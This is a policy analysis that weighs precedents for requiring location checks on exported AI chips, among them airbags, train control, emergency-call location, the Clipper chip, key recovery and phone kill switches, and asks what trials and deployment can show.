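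In May 1975 General Motors told regulators that its airbags had inflated in only 44 crashes, mostly at low speed, and that this was too little evidence to justify replacing seat belts. GM was right about the evidence, but it had decided how many cars with airbags to build and how hard to promote them. A manufacturer can keep evidence about a product scarce, without hiding any, by making little effort to sell it.

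### The large trial that never started

George Eads, an economist in the White House's price-monitoring council, suggested fitting airbags to 500,000 cars a year at government expense. Ford and Chrysler also wanted a very large field test. James Gregory, the head of NHTSA, refused to suspend work on the rule while waiting for one.

By April 1976 the airbags had inflated 89 times, in crashes that caused four deaths and 20 moderate or severe injuries. Gregory admitted that the field data were the weakest part of his case. He still recommended a mandate, because a larger trial would cost $50 million and take years.

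In December 1976 the Transportation Secretary, William Coleman, chose the trial instead. He was already convinced that airbags worked and expected passive restraints to prevent 12,000 deaths a year, but he worried about public opinion. Drivers had hated the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until they fastened their belts, and in 1974 Congress had banned regulators from requiring it. Coleman thought a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars would persuade people that airbags were different.

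The following month Ford agreed to build 140,000 airbag cars for the 1980 and 1981 model years, and General Motors agreed to have capacity for 300,000. The carmakers had insisted that the agreements end if the government proposed a new mandate. Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, proposed one in March 1977, so the trial ended before either company had built a car for it. Adams thought the trial would delay protection by five to eight years, just as cars were getting smaller and more dangerous in a crash.

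Edward Cole, a retired president of General Motors who had championed airbags, agreed that "another test will prove nothing". But he told Adams's public hearing that carmakers would need six years to prepare for mass production.

Adams gave up the trial in favor of a rule that would have applied to large cars from the 1982 model year and to all cars by 1984. A federal appeals court upheld the rule. Carmakers planned to comply by fitting automatic belts to about 99% of new cars, but owners could easily detach most of the designs. In 1981, before the rule took effect, a new administration repealed it, saying it could no longer predict a significant safety benefit.

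### Uncertainty as a reason to repeal

Insurers challenged the repeal and won. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983), Justice White, writing for the Supreme Court, accepted that an agency may revoke a rule because of serious uncertainty if the record supports that decision and the agency explains it. But the agency had to connect the evidence to its conclusion, not merely recite the words "substantial uncertainty", and it would generally have to explain why it was repealing the rule without first looking for more evidence.

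All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had also failed to consider requiring airbags alone, although the agency still believed that airbags worked. Four of them thought the agency had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts.

Supporters of a chip mandate can use this reasoning against an official who abandons a rule and says only that the technology is unproven. It helps them much less in Congress, which can decline to pass a bill for any reason. They might also be unable to use it in court, because Huizenga's amendment would exempt the chip rule from the general law the insurers relied on.

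The Transportation Department issued another passive-restraint rule in 1984, after what the Justice Department later described as nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation. The rule applied to a growing share of new cars over four years from September 1986. It would have lapsed if enough states had required people to wear seat belts, but too few did. By the early 1990s buyers wanted airbags, and the 1991 law required them for both front seats of all new cars and light trucks by the 1999 model year.

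### What 10,000 cars could show

In 1994 the insurer State Farm reported 27 airbag deployments for every 100 million miles its customers had driven in cars with airbags. A fleet the size of General Motors', with 10,000 cars each driven 10,000 miles a year, would cover 100 million miles and produce about 27 deployments annually.

That is enough to learn something about common injuries. According to Judge Wright (1979) in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, the decision that upheld Adams's rule, NHTSA estimated that 60 people in the fleet would have been injured in frontal crashes without airbags. The agency recorded 29 injuries, about 52% fewer. Even if the estimate of 60 was exactly right, so few injuries leave room for chance, and the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

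The fleet could provide much less evidence about deaths. In the mid-1970s the United States had more than 100 million cars and about 45,000 road deaths a year, so 10,000 typical cars would account for at most four or five deaths a year. If airbags prevented a quarter of those, they would save about one life a year, too few to distinguish from chance.

The early results were worse than expected. Agency statisticians had predicted no more than one death in the frontal crashes, but by April 1976 there had been four. If the true average was one, four or more deaths would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

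Wright counted five deaths by 1979 but thought the sample too small to undermine the agency's conclusions. He added that probably no restraint could have prevented three of them. Even if so, an average effectiveness rate already allows for some crashes that nobody could survive, so setting those crashes aside afterwards makes the airbags look better than they were. NHTSA should have taken the result as a sign that its estimates might be too high.

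Deaths caused by the airbags themselves were rarer still. NHTSA attributed 175 deaths to airbags between 1990 and 2000, in about 3.3 million deployments, or roughly one in 19,000. If *r* is the chance of such a death in one deployment, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* deployments is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. For that chance to reach 95%, *n* has to be about 3/*r* (the "rule of three"), or about 57,000 deployments here.

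| Trial | Airbag deployments | Chance of seeing at least one death caused by an airbag |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors' fleet, with about 200 crashes by 1978 | 200 | 1% |
| 500,000 cars for one year | 1,350 | 7% |
| 500,000 cars for ten years | 13,500 | 51% |
| 21 million cars for one year | 57,000 | 95% |

These figures assume that all airbags are equally dangerous and all cars carry similar passengers. General Motors' design differed from those of the 1990s, and a fleet driven mostly by families would have revealed a danger to children sooner. But even Coleman's trial would probably not have revealed that danger.

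The same rule helps in interpreting a successful trial. If a device completes *n* tests without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, but it may not be zero. If 100,000 chips completed a round of location checks without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, or 300 false alarms per round across ten million chips.

### The early warning about children

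Researchers discovered that an airbag could kill a child without needing 21 million cars to find out. Lawrence Patrick and Gerald Nyquist of Wayne State University showed the danger in 1972, before General Motors sold its first airbag car to the public. In experiments sponsored by the company, they inflated airbags against baboons, which stood in for small children, and found that a baboon out of its normal position could suffer serious or fatal injuries.

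General Motors engineers presented a possible solution at the same conference. They had varied the speed of inflation, used porous fabric and unrolled the bag from lower on the dashboard. Tests with dummies representing three-year-olds then gave favourable results.

Over the next few years, regulators and judges began to treat the problem as solved or nearly solved. Peck noted that the supplier Eaton expected to overcome the danger to a child standing near the dashboard soon. In 1975 IIHS surveyed 4,602 children in cars leaving shopping centres and found only 123 in positions where an airbag would hit them early. IIHS used the result to question how much the danger mattered. But hard braking can throw an unrestrained child forward just before a crash, so a survey of ordinary driving would have understated the risk.

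Another warning came from the trial fleet, where an unrestrained infant lying on a front seat died in a crash. Investigators doubted that any restraint could have prevented the death. In 1979 Wright still acknowledged that an airbag might injure a child who was out of position, but he relied on newer inflators that started more gently.

Gentler airbags were possible, but the rule did not require them. The main crash test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, which gave carmakers a reason to fit fast, powerful airbags. In the 1990s these airbags began to kill children and small adults in low-speed crashes they would otherwise have survived. IIHS later put the total at more than 290 deaths from 1990 to 2008, nearly 90% of them in vehicles made before the 1998 model year.

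NHTSA changed its rules in 1997 to allow less forceful airbags. In 2000 it added tests with dummies representing children and small women, including some placed close to the airbag. Regulators could have written similar tests in the 1970s, although they would first have needed suitable dummies. The long delay did not prevent the deaths, because regulators had not used it to incorporate the baboon results into the standard.

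### The cost of waiting for airbags

NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives in the United States from 1987 to 2017, more than 150 times the number of deaths IIHS attributed to them. Airbags still saved fewer lives than their supporters had predicted. In 1977 NHTSA expected passive restraints to prevent about 9,000 deaths a year once every car had them, but it estimates that airbags saved about 2,800 lives in 2017. The number was lower partly because far more people were wearing seat belts by then.

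A rough calculation shows how many deaths an earlier mandate could have prevented. In 1994 NHTSA estimated that driver airbags reduced drivers' deaths by 8% to 12% at the rate of belt use at the time. About 15,000 car drivers a year died in the late 1970s, so a reduction of that size would have saved 1,200 to 1,800 of them annually once every car had an airbag. The real figure was probably higher, because fewer people wore belts in the 1970s and airbags help unbelted drivers more.

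Each year of delay therefore led to several times as many deaths as the airbags' early design faults caused in two decades. This is a strong argument against waiting for a trial large enough to find every fault. It does not show that the 1972 rule was ready, because carmakers still had no reliable way to test whether they complied with it.

### A trial that would have answered sooner

Regulators could have tested for the rare, dangerous cases separately, in laboratories, by placing dummies of children and small adults as close to the airbag as a real passenger might get. In a road trial, they would have had to wait for those cases to occur. Even if all 200 or so crashes in the General Motors fleet had involved a child, the IIHS survey suggests that only about five of the children would have been too close to the airbag.

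A road trial was better suited to measuring reliability and ordinary injuries. Government agencies and large companies could have assigned cars with and without airbags to their drivers at random, so that cautious drivers choosing airbags would not distort the comparison. Investigators would have examined every crash. With 100,000 airbag cars, they could have expected about 270 deployments a year, ten times as many as General Motors' fleet would produce.

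The trial could have run without delaying the mandate. Adams allowed more than four years before his rule took effect, and Coleman's 1980 and 1981 models would have gone on sale during that time. But the agreements had a clause that cancelled them when a new mandate was proposed, so the trial could not continue alongside the rule. A better contract would have kept the trial going and let NHTSA adjust the rule to the results.

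Regulators could likewise split a chip trial into tests by skilled attackers and a pilot to count false alarms in ordinary data centres. Both could run while the Commerce Department wrote the rule.

### Forty years of recommendations on train control

Positive train control stops a train if its driver fails to. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position, receives speed limits and signal information by radio, and calculates the train's braking distance. If the driver does not slow down in time, the computer applies the brakes. The system is meant to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, and accidents in which a train enters a work zone or runs through a switch left in the wrong position.

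The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot issue rules. It began calling for automatic train control after two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, killing four people. In 1990 the board put the technology on its first list of most wanted safety improvements.

Railways tested train control on a small scale. Burlington Northern tried an early version in northern Minnesota in the late 1980s, and by the early 2000s Amtrak was using two different systems, one in Michigan and one on parts of the line between Washington and Boston. Burlington Northern's successor, BNSF, began a pilot in Illinois soon afterwards. These projects showed that the equipment could stop a train, but not that dozens of railways could make their equipment work together.

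The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, repeatedly told Congress that the safety benefits of train control would not cover its cost. The agency did not doubt that train control would save lives, but the accidents it could prevent were too rare to justify equipping tens of thousands of miles of track. A larger pilot would not have changed that conclusion unless it had shown large savings in fuel or time.

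### The 2008 law

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had been sending text messages. The House and Senate had already passed different rail safety bills, and the accident gave Congress a reason to reconcile them quickly. President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act 34 days after the crash.

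The law required train control by the end of 2015 on main lines with regular passenger service and on the largest freight railways' busier lines that carried certain toxic gases. Congress was worried about chemical accidents as well as collisions. In 2005 a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, had run through a wrongly set switch and released chlorine, and nine people died.

When the FRA issued its detailed rule in 2010, it estimated that the rule would cost $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over twenty years, depending on how it discounted future spending, and produce only about $440 million to $674 million in safety benefits. The agency went ahead because Congress had required it to.

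### Radio, suppliers and shared tracks

The railways needed radio frequencies along their entire routes, but the law did not set any aside. The large freight companies bought frequencies through a joint venture. Commuter railways had to find their own, sometimes in cities where other users already held them. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission halted work on thousands of antenna poles because the railways had not completed the required reviews of historic and tribal sites. Agreeing on a faster process took about a year.

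Only a few companies made train control equipment, and every railway wanted it at the same time. Engineers who understood signalling were also scarce. Smaller passenger railways had to compete with much richer freight companies for suppliers.

American railways also use each other's tracks, so one company's locomotives had to be able to process another's signals. Engineers had to agree on common message formats and then test each combination of locomotive, software and track. A pilot on one railway would have revealed few of these problems, but one with several railways on a busy shared line would have revealed more and could have been run before Congress chose the date.

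By 2015 most railways were going to miss the deadline. The large freight companies warned that they would stop carrying toxic chemicals and stop letting passenger trains use their tracks rather than break the law. In October Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed extensions to the end of 2020 for railways that had made enough progress. Most railways used these extensions.

Seven months before the original deadline, an Amtrak train derailed on a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit, killing eight people. Amtrak had train control elsewhere on the same route but had not yet activated it there. After the deadline moved, three people died when a speeding Amtrak train derailed in DuPont, Washington, in December 2017. Two more died in Cayce, South Carolina, two months later, when an Amtrak train ran through a wrongly set switch and hit a parked freight train.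 The freight company had turned off the signals on that stretch of track while its workers installed train control, so the installation had temporarily made the track more dangerous.

### What train control cost and achieved

On 29 December 2020 the FRA announced that train control was operating on all 57,536 miles of route where the law required it. That was about 41% of the national network. Industry groups, which had an interest in stressing the cost, estimated it at more than $11 billion for the large freight railways and about $4 billion for commuter railways.

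The National Transportation Safety Board has counted 154 accidents since 1969 that train control could have prevented, with 305 deaths and more than 6,800 injuries. That averages about three accidents and six deaths a year. If the system prevented all such accidents for twenty years, it would save about 120 lives at a cost of roughly $125 million each. This estimate leaves out injuries, property damage and the chance of a large chemical release in a city, but those benefits would have to be very large to justify the cost.

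The actual benefit is hard to measure because preventable accidents were already rare. If they had continued at three a year, a year without any would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Several such years would be good evidence that the system works, but investigators would have to allow for changes in traffic and other safety measures. Counting how often the system applies the brakes is less informative, because a driver might have braked a moment later anyway. Train control also does little for the much larger number of people who die at level crossings or while walking on the tracks.

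### Claims each side can make about chips

The trade associations can point out that the seven-year railway deadline was too short even though the technology had worked in pilots. Huizenga's amendment allows one year. Location checks would also depend on things chipmakers do not control, including customers' networks and the servers that time the replies. If those caused problems, Congress might have to extend the deadline, as it did for the railways.

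Supporters of a mandate can answer that train control had reached only a few lines after forty years of recommendations and pilots, and reached every line the law covered after twelve years of legal pressure. They can also argue that chips would be easier, because a handful of companies make most of them and the checks need no new radio network. The amendment lets a customer use audits while engineers solve a technical problem, a substitute that railways did not have.

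Whether it is worse to delay a mandate or to pass it before trials depends on how much harm the measure prevents. Delaying airbags did great harm because crashes killed so many people every year. A longer schedule for train control would probably have led to far fewer deaths than the airbag delay did, and the railways might have saved money by settling on common equipment and securing radio frequencies first. Given Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, the case of chips is closer to airbags if location checks would stop a large share of diversion, and closer to train control if they would stop very little.

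## Location, wiretap and anti-theft features required in telephones

A location check would be a security feature that the holder of an electronic device may not want, and its closest precedents are in telephones. Since the 1990s, American governments have required or promoted features that let networks locate emergency callers, investigators listen to calls, and owners disable stolen phones. CTIA, the wireless association that signed the July 2025 chip letter, took part in the disputes over emergency location and stolen phones.

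### Locating emergency callers

Operators at 911, the American emergency number, can look up the address of a landline, but a mobile phone could be anywhere. In 1996, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, ordered mobile carriers to locate emergency callers, before the technology for doing so was in wide use. Its order, *Compatibility of Wireless Services With Enhanced 911* (1996), gave carriers 18 months to pass on the caller's number and the location of the mast that picked up the call. They had five years, until October 2001, to find the caller's latitude and longitude to within 125 metres in 67% of cases.

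The industry had accepted this timetable, which the FCC took from an agreement between public safety organisations and the cellular trade association, now CTIA. A carrier had to act only if a local emergency call centre asked for the data and could use it, and if somebody had arranged a way to pay for the work.

The 1996 plan assumed that carriers would locate phones from their own masts. In October 1999 the FCC also allowed phone-based methods, such as a built-in GPS receiver, according to eWeek's *E911 Remains Elusive*. These had to be accurate to within 50 metres for 67% of calls and 150 metres for 95%. The limits for mast-based methods were 100 and 300 metres.

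Verizon chose a mast-based location method in November 2000, tested it and concluded that no such method would be ready in time. It switched to GPS phones and asked for an extension. In *Request for Waiver by Verizon Wireless* (2001), the FCC acknowledged that it had known the schedule was aggressive. It granted the extension with some changes, required quarterly reports and kept the final deadline of 31 December 2005 for 95% of customers to have phones that could be located.

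A carrier that told the FCC the technology was unready could get an extension only if it listed the methods it had considered, explained why none would comply, came as close to compliance as it could and showed a clear path to full compliance. Huizenga's chip amendment has no comparable waiver for a location check that performs badly.

Sprint sold its first compliant phone on the day of the deadline. According to a statement published by the FCC (2001), the agency had not considered a phone-based method when it issued its 1996 order, and Sprint's was more than twice as accurate as the agency had then thought possible. The FCC correctly predicted that carriers could locate callers, but not how they would do it. Its rule still worked because it set a required accuracy and, after 1999, left the method open.

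Most large carriers still missed the October 2001 date, according to Urgent Communications' *E911*. AT&T Wireless paid a $2 million fine for failing to sell phones with the feature, and the FCC refused to extend Cingular's and T-Mobile's waivers.

Call centres were also slow. Washington Technology's *GAO* (2003) reported a finding by Congress's audit office, the GAO, that only 18% of them were receiving precise locations by October 2003. The office put the cost of deployment at more than $8 billion over five years and found that some states had spent money raised for it on unrelated purposes. A larger trial of the phones would not have fixed these problems. Chip checks would likewise depend on a public agency with enough staff to follow up the alerts.

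### A date first and a number later

An ambulance crew can't tell from latitude and longitude which floor to go to. In 2015 the FCC adopted rules for indoor calls that required carriers to locate callers accurately in 50% of all mobile 911 calls within three years, 70% within five and 80% within six (FCC, 2015).

For height, by contrast, the agency set deadlines for the 25 largest markets (April 2021) and the 50 largest (April 2023) before saying how accurate the height had to be. It told the national carriers to test the technology and propose a figure by August 2018.

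According to the FCC, one company, NextNav, had already placed callers within 3 metres of their true height more than 67% of the time in cities and rural areas in 2012, and in 2013 it reported accuracy within 3.2 metres for 80% of calls. The agency wanted results from a wider test bed, which an independent administrator would run in real buildings in dense urban, urban, suburban and rural areas.

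In the 2018 tests, NextNav's system located 80% of calls to within 1.8 metres vertically, and a rival system, Polaris, located 80% to within 4.8 metres, according to RCR Wireless' *What is Z-axis location information for wireless 911 calls?*. CTIA proposed a standard of 5 metres for 80% of calls, but the FCC proposed 3 metres. If floors are about 3 metres apart, a 3-metre error could send a crew to the next floor, and a 5-metre error nearly two floors away.

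While the 3-metre standard was still a proposal, CTIA said that the systems "must be further evaluated" to see whether they could meet it. The FCC adopted the standard in November 2019. The carriers later asked for a weaker standard or later deadlines, and the FCC refused in July 2020. CTIA then argued in a petition that the COVID-19 pandemic had made it impossible to validate the technology, because testers could not safely enter buildings. The FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2021) rejected the petition.

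AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon missed the April 2021 deadline. Under settlements that June, each paid $100,000, began sending height data at once and got another year to meet the 3-metre standard. Testing resumed in December 2021. In June 2022 all three certified that they had met it by the new April 2022 deadline, according to the FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025).

They did so with software from Google and Apple, which combines satellite signals, Wi-Fi and the phone's own sensors. The 2018 results came from other systems. In six test cities, the share of 911 calls that carriers located with such software rose from 17% in 2017 to 80% in 2022. CTIA was right that the 2018 tests left doubts about the systems tested, but a different technology met the standard about a year late.

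This schedule is a useful model for a chip rule. Carriers knew from 2015 that a requirement was coming and when, so they had a reason to test, and the FCC had test results before it set the number. Huizenga's amendment sets a date but doesn't require officials to set a number.

### Passing the test and finding the caller

The carriers' certifications did not end the argument, because they relied on an average that, following an industry standard, weighted results from the four kinds of area by the number of 911 calls from each. Most calls come from suburbs, so the average gave little weight to tall buildings in city centres, where height matters most.

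Suppose 70% of calls come from suburbs, where the system succeeds 88% of the time, and 30% come from cities, where it succeeds 65% of the time (these figures are invented). The weighted average is 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 65%, or about 81%, so the system meets an 80% standard even though it fails on 35% of calls in cities, where it is needed.

Outsiders could not easily check whether anything like this had happened. The carriers and CTIA submitted the test reports confidentially, and public safety organisations that saw some of them had to sign strict non-disclosure agreements. In 2025 the FCC proposed requiring a system to pass separately in each kind of area, and letting the main public safety organisations get the data and challenge a result.

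Even an accurate height measurement could be useless to a call centre, because the rules made carriers report height above an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's surface. Few call centres could convert that into height above the street, let alone a floor number. The FCC proposed to make carriers do the conversion.

Public safety organisations had always preferred a street address with a flat or room number. In 2014 the carriers committed to building a national database of indoor beacons and Wi-Fi hotspots that would supply these addresses. They abandoned it in February 2020, citing problems with testing and a lack of participation by others. In 2023 and part of 2024, less than 1% of mobile 911 calls came with such an address.

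The FCC does not appear to have finalized its 2025 proposals. APCO, an association of emergency communications officials, lists no filings of its own in the case after June 2025 (*Public filings*, current to May 2026). *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2026), an FCC order from May 2026, still describes rules under which carriers certify their own compliance without submitting test data. Thirty years after the first rule, finding people indoors is still hard. *Fire Chiefs Reverse Opposition to NextNav Proposal* (Keith, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the International Association of Fire Chiefs asked the FCC to keep testing ways to locate firefighters inside buildings, because existing systems may not show which floor they are on.

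An average success rate could also mislead under a chip rule. If 99% of chips are with honest customers, a check could have an excellent overall success rate and still miss most of the smuggled ones. The Commerce Department would need separate results for honest data centres and for testers trying to cheat. Emergency location provides no evidence about how a check performs against cheating, because people who dial 911 usually want the network to find them.

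### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 President Bill Clinton's administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt phone calls but leave the government a way to listen. Each chip had its own secret key. Two government agencies would each hold half of the key, and investigators with legal authority could ask for both halves.

Two Clipper phones agreed on a temporary key for each call. The sending chip then transmitted a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This block contained the temporary key, scrambled with the chip's own secret key, along with the chip's identification number and a checksum to show whether the block was intact. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the checksum was right, so users could not simply leave the block out.

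In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published a way around this. Because the checksum was only 16 bits long, a random block would pass about once in every 65,536 (2^16) tries. Blaze estimated that finding one that passed would take about 42 minutes on average. The receiving chip would accept the fake block, but investigators would learn nothing from it, so people could use the government's encryption without giving the government access.

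Opponents of the Chip Security Act sometimes misdescribe this flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says it "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor", but it actually let users escape authorised access. The difference matters for chips too. The danger that a smuggler will fake a chip's location to defeat the check is separate from the danger that an intruder will use the check to break into an honest customer's data centre, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

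Blaze found the flaw by working with prototype hardware in a laboratory, without a national deployment. This supports the trade associations' request for adversarial testing but not their demand for validation at global scale.

The Clipper chip was voluntary for private users, and the government hoped its own purchases would create a market. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip, according to the Center.

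### Key recovery and the argument from scale

The administration next used export controls to promote key recovery, under which companies or other outside bodies would hold spare keys that the government could request. From the end of 1996, American firms could export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to build key recovery into their products within two years. Key recovery is therefore a closer precedent than Clipper for the Chip Security Act, which also ties a security feature to permission to export.

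On 21 May 1997 eleven leading cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, published a report on the risks of key recovery. Announcing the report, Davidson (1997) quoted its conclusion that building a secure system on the scale the government wanted was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field". Blaze said such systems were extraordinarily hard to design, build and operate safely, according to Nextgov's *Experts pan administration's key-recovery infrastructure* (1997). He added that they would take something engineers could do almost for free and make it expensive.

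This objection sounds like the trade associations' complaint about location checks, but the cryptographers explained why scale itself would cause harm. Every spare key creates another path to a private message. Employees who handle the keys could abuse them, and a large store of keys would attract thieves. Storing keys also undoes forward secrecy, the practice of discarding each temporary key so that nobody can decrypt old messages later.

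The risk of a serious breach also grows with the number of key holders. Suppose 1,000 organisations held keys and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious breach in any year (both figures are invented). If the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A pilot with five organisations would probably run for years without a serious breach.

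The cryptographers also argued that "the onus is on the advocates of key recovery" to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, as quoted in Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*. In the 1998 second edition of *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, they wrote that their main finding was still "substantively unchallenged" after a year. That was their own assessment, but the government never produced a working system that refuted it.

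In January 2000 the government began to allow exports of strong encryption without key recovery. The technical objection had prevailed, but it was not the only reason for the change. Foreign customers could buy encryption elsewhere, free software was already spreading, and many Americans objected to government access no matter how well it worked.

### Wiretaps

In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required phone companies to design their networks so that they could carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The company controls the equipment and switches on the tap, and it generally does not have to decrypt messages that customers encrypted themselves.

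Intruders have since abused systems of this kind. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, somebody used the interception functions built into a mobile network to wiretap senior officials, including the prime minister. In 2024 American officials said hackers linked to China had broken into several US phone companies and copied some information connected with court-ordered surveillance requests.

Neither case proves that the legal requirement let the intruders in. The American law did not apply in Greece, and the hackers in 2024 exploited ordinary weaknesses in the companies' networks. But once inside, the intruders in both cases found systems that could show them private communications or whom the government was watching. They went unnoticed for months while the networks worked normally, so years of smooth operation are weak evidence that an access feature is secure.

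### Locks for stolen phones

In 2013 prosecutors across the United States called for phones to have a kill switch, a feature that would let owners disable a stolen phone. Thieves would have less reason to steal phones if they could not resell them in working order. The campaign's leaders included George Gascón, San Francisco's district attorney, and Eric Schneiderman, New York's attorney general.

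CTIA objected that hackers might use a kill switch to disable the phones of officials and emergency workers, and that owners who recovered their phones might be unable to use them again. It preferred a shared database that carriers could use to refuse service to stolen phones, though foreign carriers that did not take part could still connect them. Carriers sold replacements for stolen phones, usually at full price, and PhoneArena's *As new kill-switch bill becomes law in California* gives that as the reason they fought the bill.

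Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013, before any law required it. The feature stops anyone from reactivating a missing iPhone without the owner's account details. Owners had to turn it on at first, but it became the default in September 2014. In April 2014, while several states were considering legislation, CTIA announced that manufacturers and carriers had voluntarily committed to offer an anti-theft tool on new phones from July 2015.

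Minnesota passed the first state kill-switch law in May 2014. It required the feature to be available, while California's law, signed in August, required it to be on by default, according to Fortune's *Smartphone thieves meet California's kill switch* (2014). Both laws took effect on 1 July 2015. Some critics feared conflicting state rules, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Minnesota passes first-in-nation smart phone 'kill switch' law* reported a warning that state-by-state laws would stifle innovation. The major manufacturers eventually applied California's rules nationwide, according to FindLaw's *Smartphone kill switch is here and already reducing theft*. By then CTIA was arguing that locks would make theft pointless.

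### Whether the laws or the locks reduced theft

Consumer Reports estimated from surveys that Americans had 1.6 million smartphones stolen in 2012, 3.1 million in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, according to eWeek. The estimate fell by about a third from 2013 to 2014 but remained above the 2012 level. eWeek called the fall early evidence that the kill-switch law was working.

The timing suggests that state laws requiring anti-theft features did not cause the fall in iPhone theft, because none had taken effect by the end of 2014. iClarified's *Activation Lock Decreases iPhone Theft by 25% in New York* reported falls of 25% in New York, 40% in San Francisco and 50% in London before California's law took effect. London was not subject to any state's law.

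Comparing brands gives better evidence that the lock itself helped. In June 2014 the prosecutors' campaign compared the six months before and after Apple introduced Activation Lock. In San Francisco, iPhone robberies fell by 38% while Samsung phone robberies rose by 12%. In London, thefts of Apple devices fell by 24% while thefts of Samsung devices rose by 3%. A general fall in crime would not explain that difference. Some thieves may have switched brands, however, in which case total thefts fell by less than the Apple figures suggest.

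The threat of a law may still have mattered. Prosecutors were pressing Apple before it released the lock, and it made the lock a default within weeks of California's law. Consumer Reports (2015) described the company as "well ahead of the deadline", which could mean that Apple wanted the feature anyway or that it expected a mandate and moved early.

The laws probably had more effect on Android phones, which had been slower to adopt locks. Researchers could test this by comparing thefts of Android phones and iPhones before and after July 2015, since most new iPhones already had the lock on by default. They could not easily compare states with and without a law, because manufacturers sold the same phones everywhere. The widely quoted figures end too early to show whether the laws had more effect on Android phones.

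CTIA's warning about hackers proved partly right on a small scale. In May 2014 somebody used stolen passwords to lock some Australian owners' iPhones remotely and demanded money. The attacker had taken over individual accounts and could not control every phone. Some thieves also adapted by watching owners enter their passcodes before stealing the phones, then using the codes to change the account settings. Apple responded in 2024 with a software update that added more identity checks.

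### Reporting, disabling and opening access

These features did very different things, and the objection that a feature was unproven was much stronger for some of them than for others.

| Feature | What it does | Who might defeat or misuse it | Can engineers update it? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-call location | Reports a phone's position | Few callers, but others may want the data | Mostly, through phone software | Carriers and software makers |
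| Clipper chip | Opens private calls | Users evading access, spies and insiders | Not without replacing the chip | Two government agencies holding keys |
| Wiretap capability | Opens calls and records | Spies and insiders | Yes, across each company's network | Phone companies, acting on court orders |
| Anti-theft lock | Disables a phone | Thieves, and hackers with stolen passwords | Yes, through phone software | The owner, through an account |
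| Ping-based chip check | Reports roughly where a chip is | Smugglers, and spies who want the data | Software yes, built-in keys no | Depends on the rule, but probably the manufacturer |

A ping-based check is closest in function to emergency location, because it doesn't need to read the customer's data or stop the chip from working. The comparison to the Clipper chip, which Nvidia has also made, is therefore a much better argument against remote shutdown or compulsory access than against a simple location check.

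Reporting location can still do harm. In 2024 the FCC fined the largest American carriers nearly $200 million in total for sharing customers' locations without proper consent, and the companies challenged the fines in court. A list of every advanced chip's location would interest a foreign intelligence service, particularly if some of the chips were in allied military systems. The Commerce Department could reduce that risk by asking only which country a chip is in and leaving detailed records with companies unless a check fails.

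The anti-theft lock is the phone feature most like a chip check in that people holding the device want to defeat it. Smugglers have money, time and physical possession of the chip, and a state might help them. The phone locks suggest that a feature can reduce theft even if some thieves get around it. But a stolen phone is worth a few hundred dollars, whereas a shipment of smuggled chips can be worth millions, so smugglers can spend far more on defeating a check.

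Updates helped the phone locks survive such attacks, and they could improve the software in a location check too. A weakness in the chip's built-in key would be closer to Clipper's problem, because fixing it might mean replacing hardware already abroad. Updates are also risky, because whoever controls them could turn a feature that only reports location into one that disables the chip. Foster's planned licensing bill would move toward such a feature by requiring a chip to verify a licence before connecting.

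Unlike Clipper and key recovery, a location check does not need a store of secrets that could unlock other people's messages. A chip can sign its replies with a private key that it keeps, and the server can check the signature with the matching public key, which is not secret. Someone who stole the server's list of public keys could not use it to impersonate a chip. The manufacturer's signing keys would need much stronger protection, because a thief could use them to vouch for fake chips or, depending on the design, to approve malicious software. Manufacturers already hold such keys for ordinary updates.

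### Evidence of a new vulnerability

The right comparison is between the same chip with and without the location check. If an attacker could already exploit a flaw through a chip's existing attestation or update system, the check did not create it. The check would create a new vulnerability if testers could do any of the following only when it was present:

- send a message that made the chip run unauthorised code, slow down or stop;
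- read a customer's data or learn what the chip was computing;
- obtain a chip's location without permission, from the chip or from the servers;
- reach a protected network through a connection that the operator had opened for the check.

A successful attempt to fake a location would show that the check was ineffective, which might be reason enough to reject it. But it would not belong on this list, because it would not show that honest customers were less safe.

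Independent engineers looking for these flaws should examine what the check can do, as well as whether they can break it. If the manufacturer can use it to send a shutdown command, customers face a new risk even if every test attack fails. An insider or a thief with the right key could send the same command, or a government could later order its use.

Reviewers could miss a flaw, as the Greek wiretaps show. But they could have more confidence in a check that accepts only one kind of short request, returns only a signed reply and cannot change anything else on the chip. If reviewers found that the check needed broader powers, the industry's security objection would be much stronger, and a successful deployment on millions of chips would not answer it.

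## What tests and deployment show about chip location verification

The trade associations complained in July 2025 that nobody had validated location checks at global scale. Researchers have since published several small tests, and Nvidia says its monitoring software covers more than 100,000 chips. These results partly address the complaint, but they are much weaker evidence that location checks can detect smuggling, because none of the published tests involved anyone trying to hide a chip.

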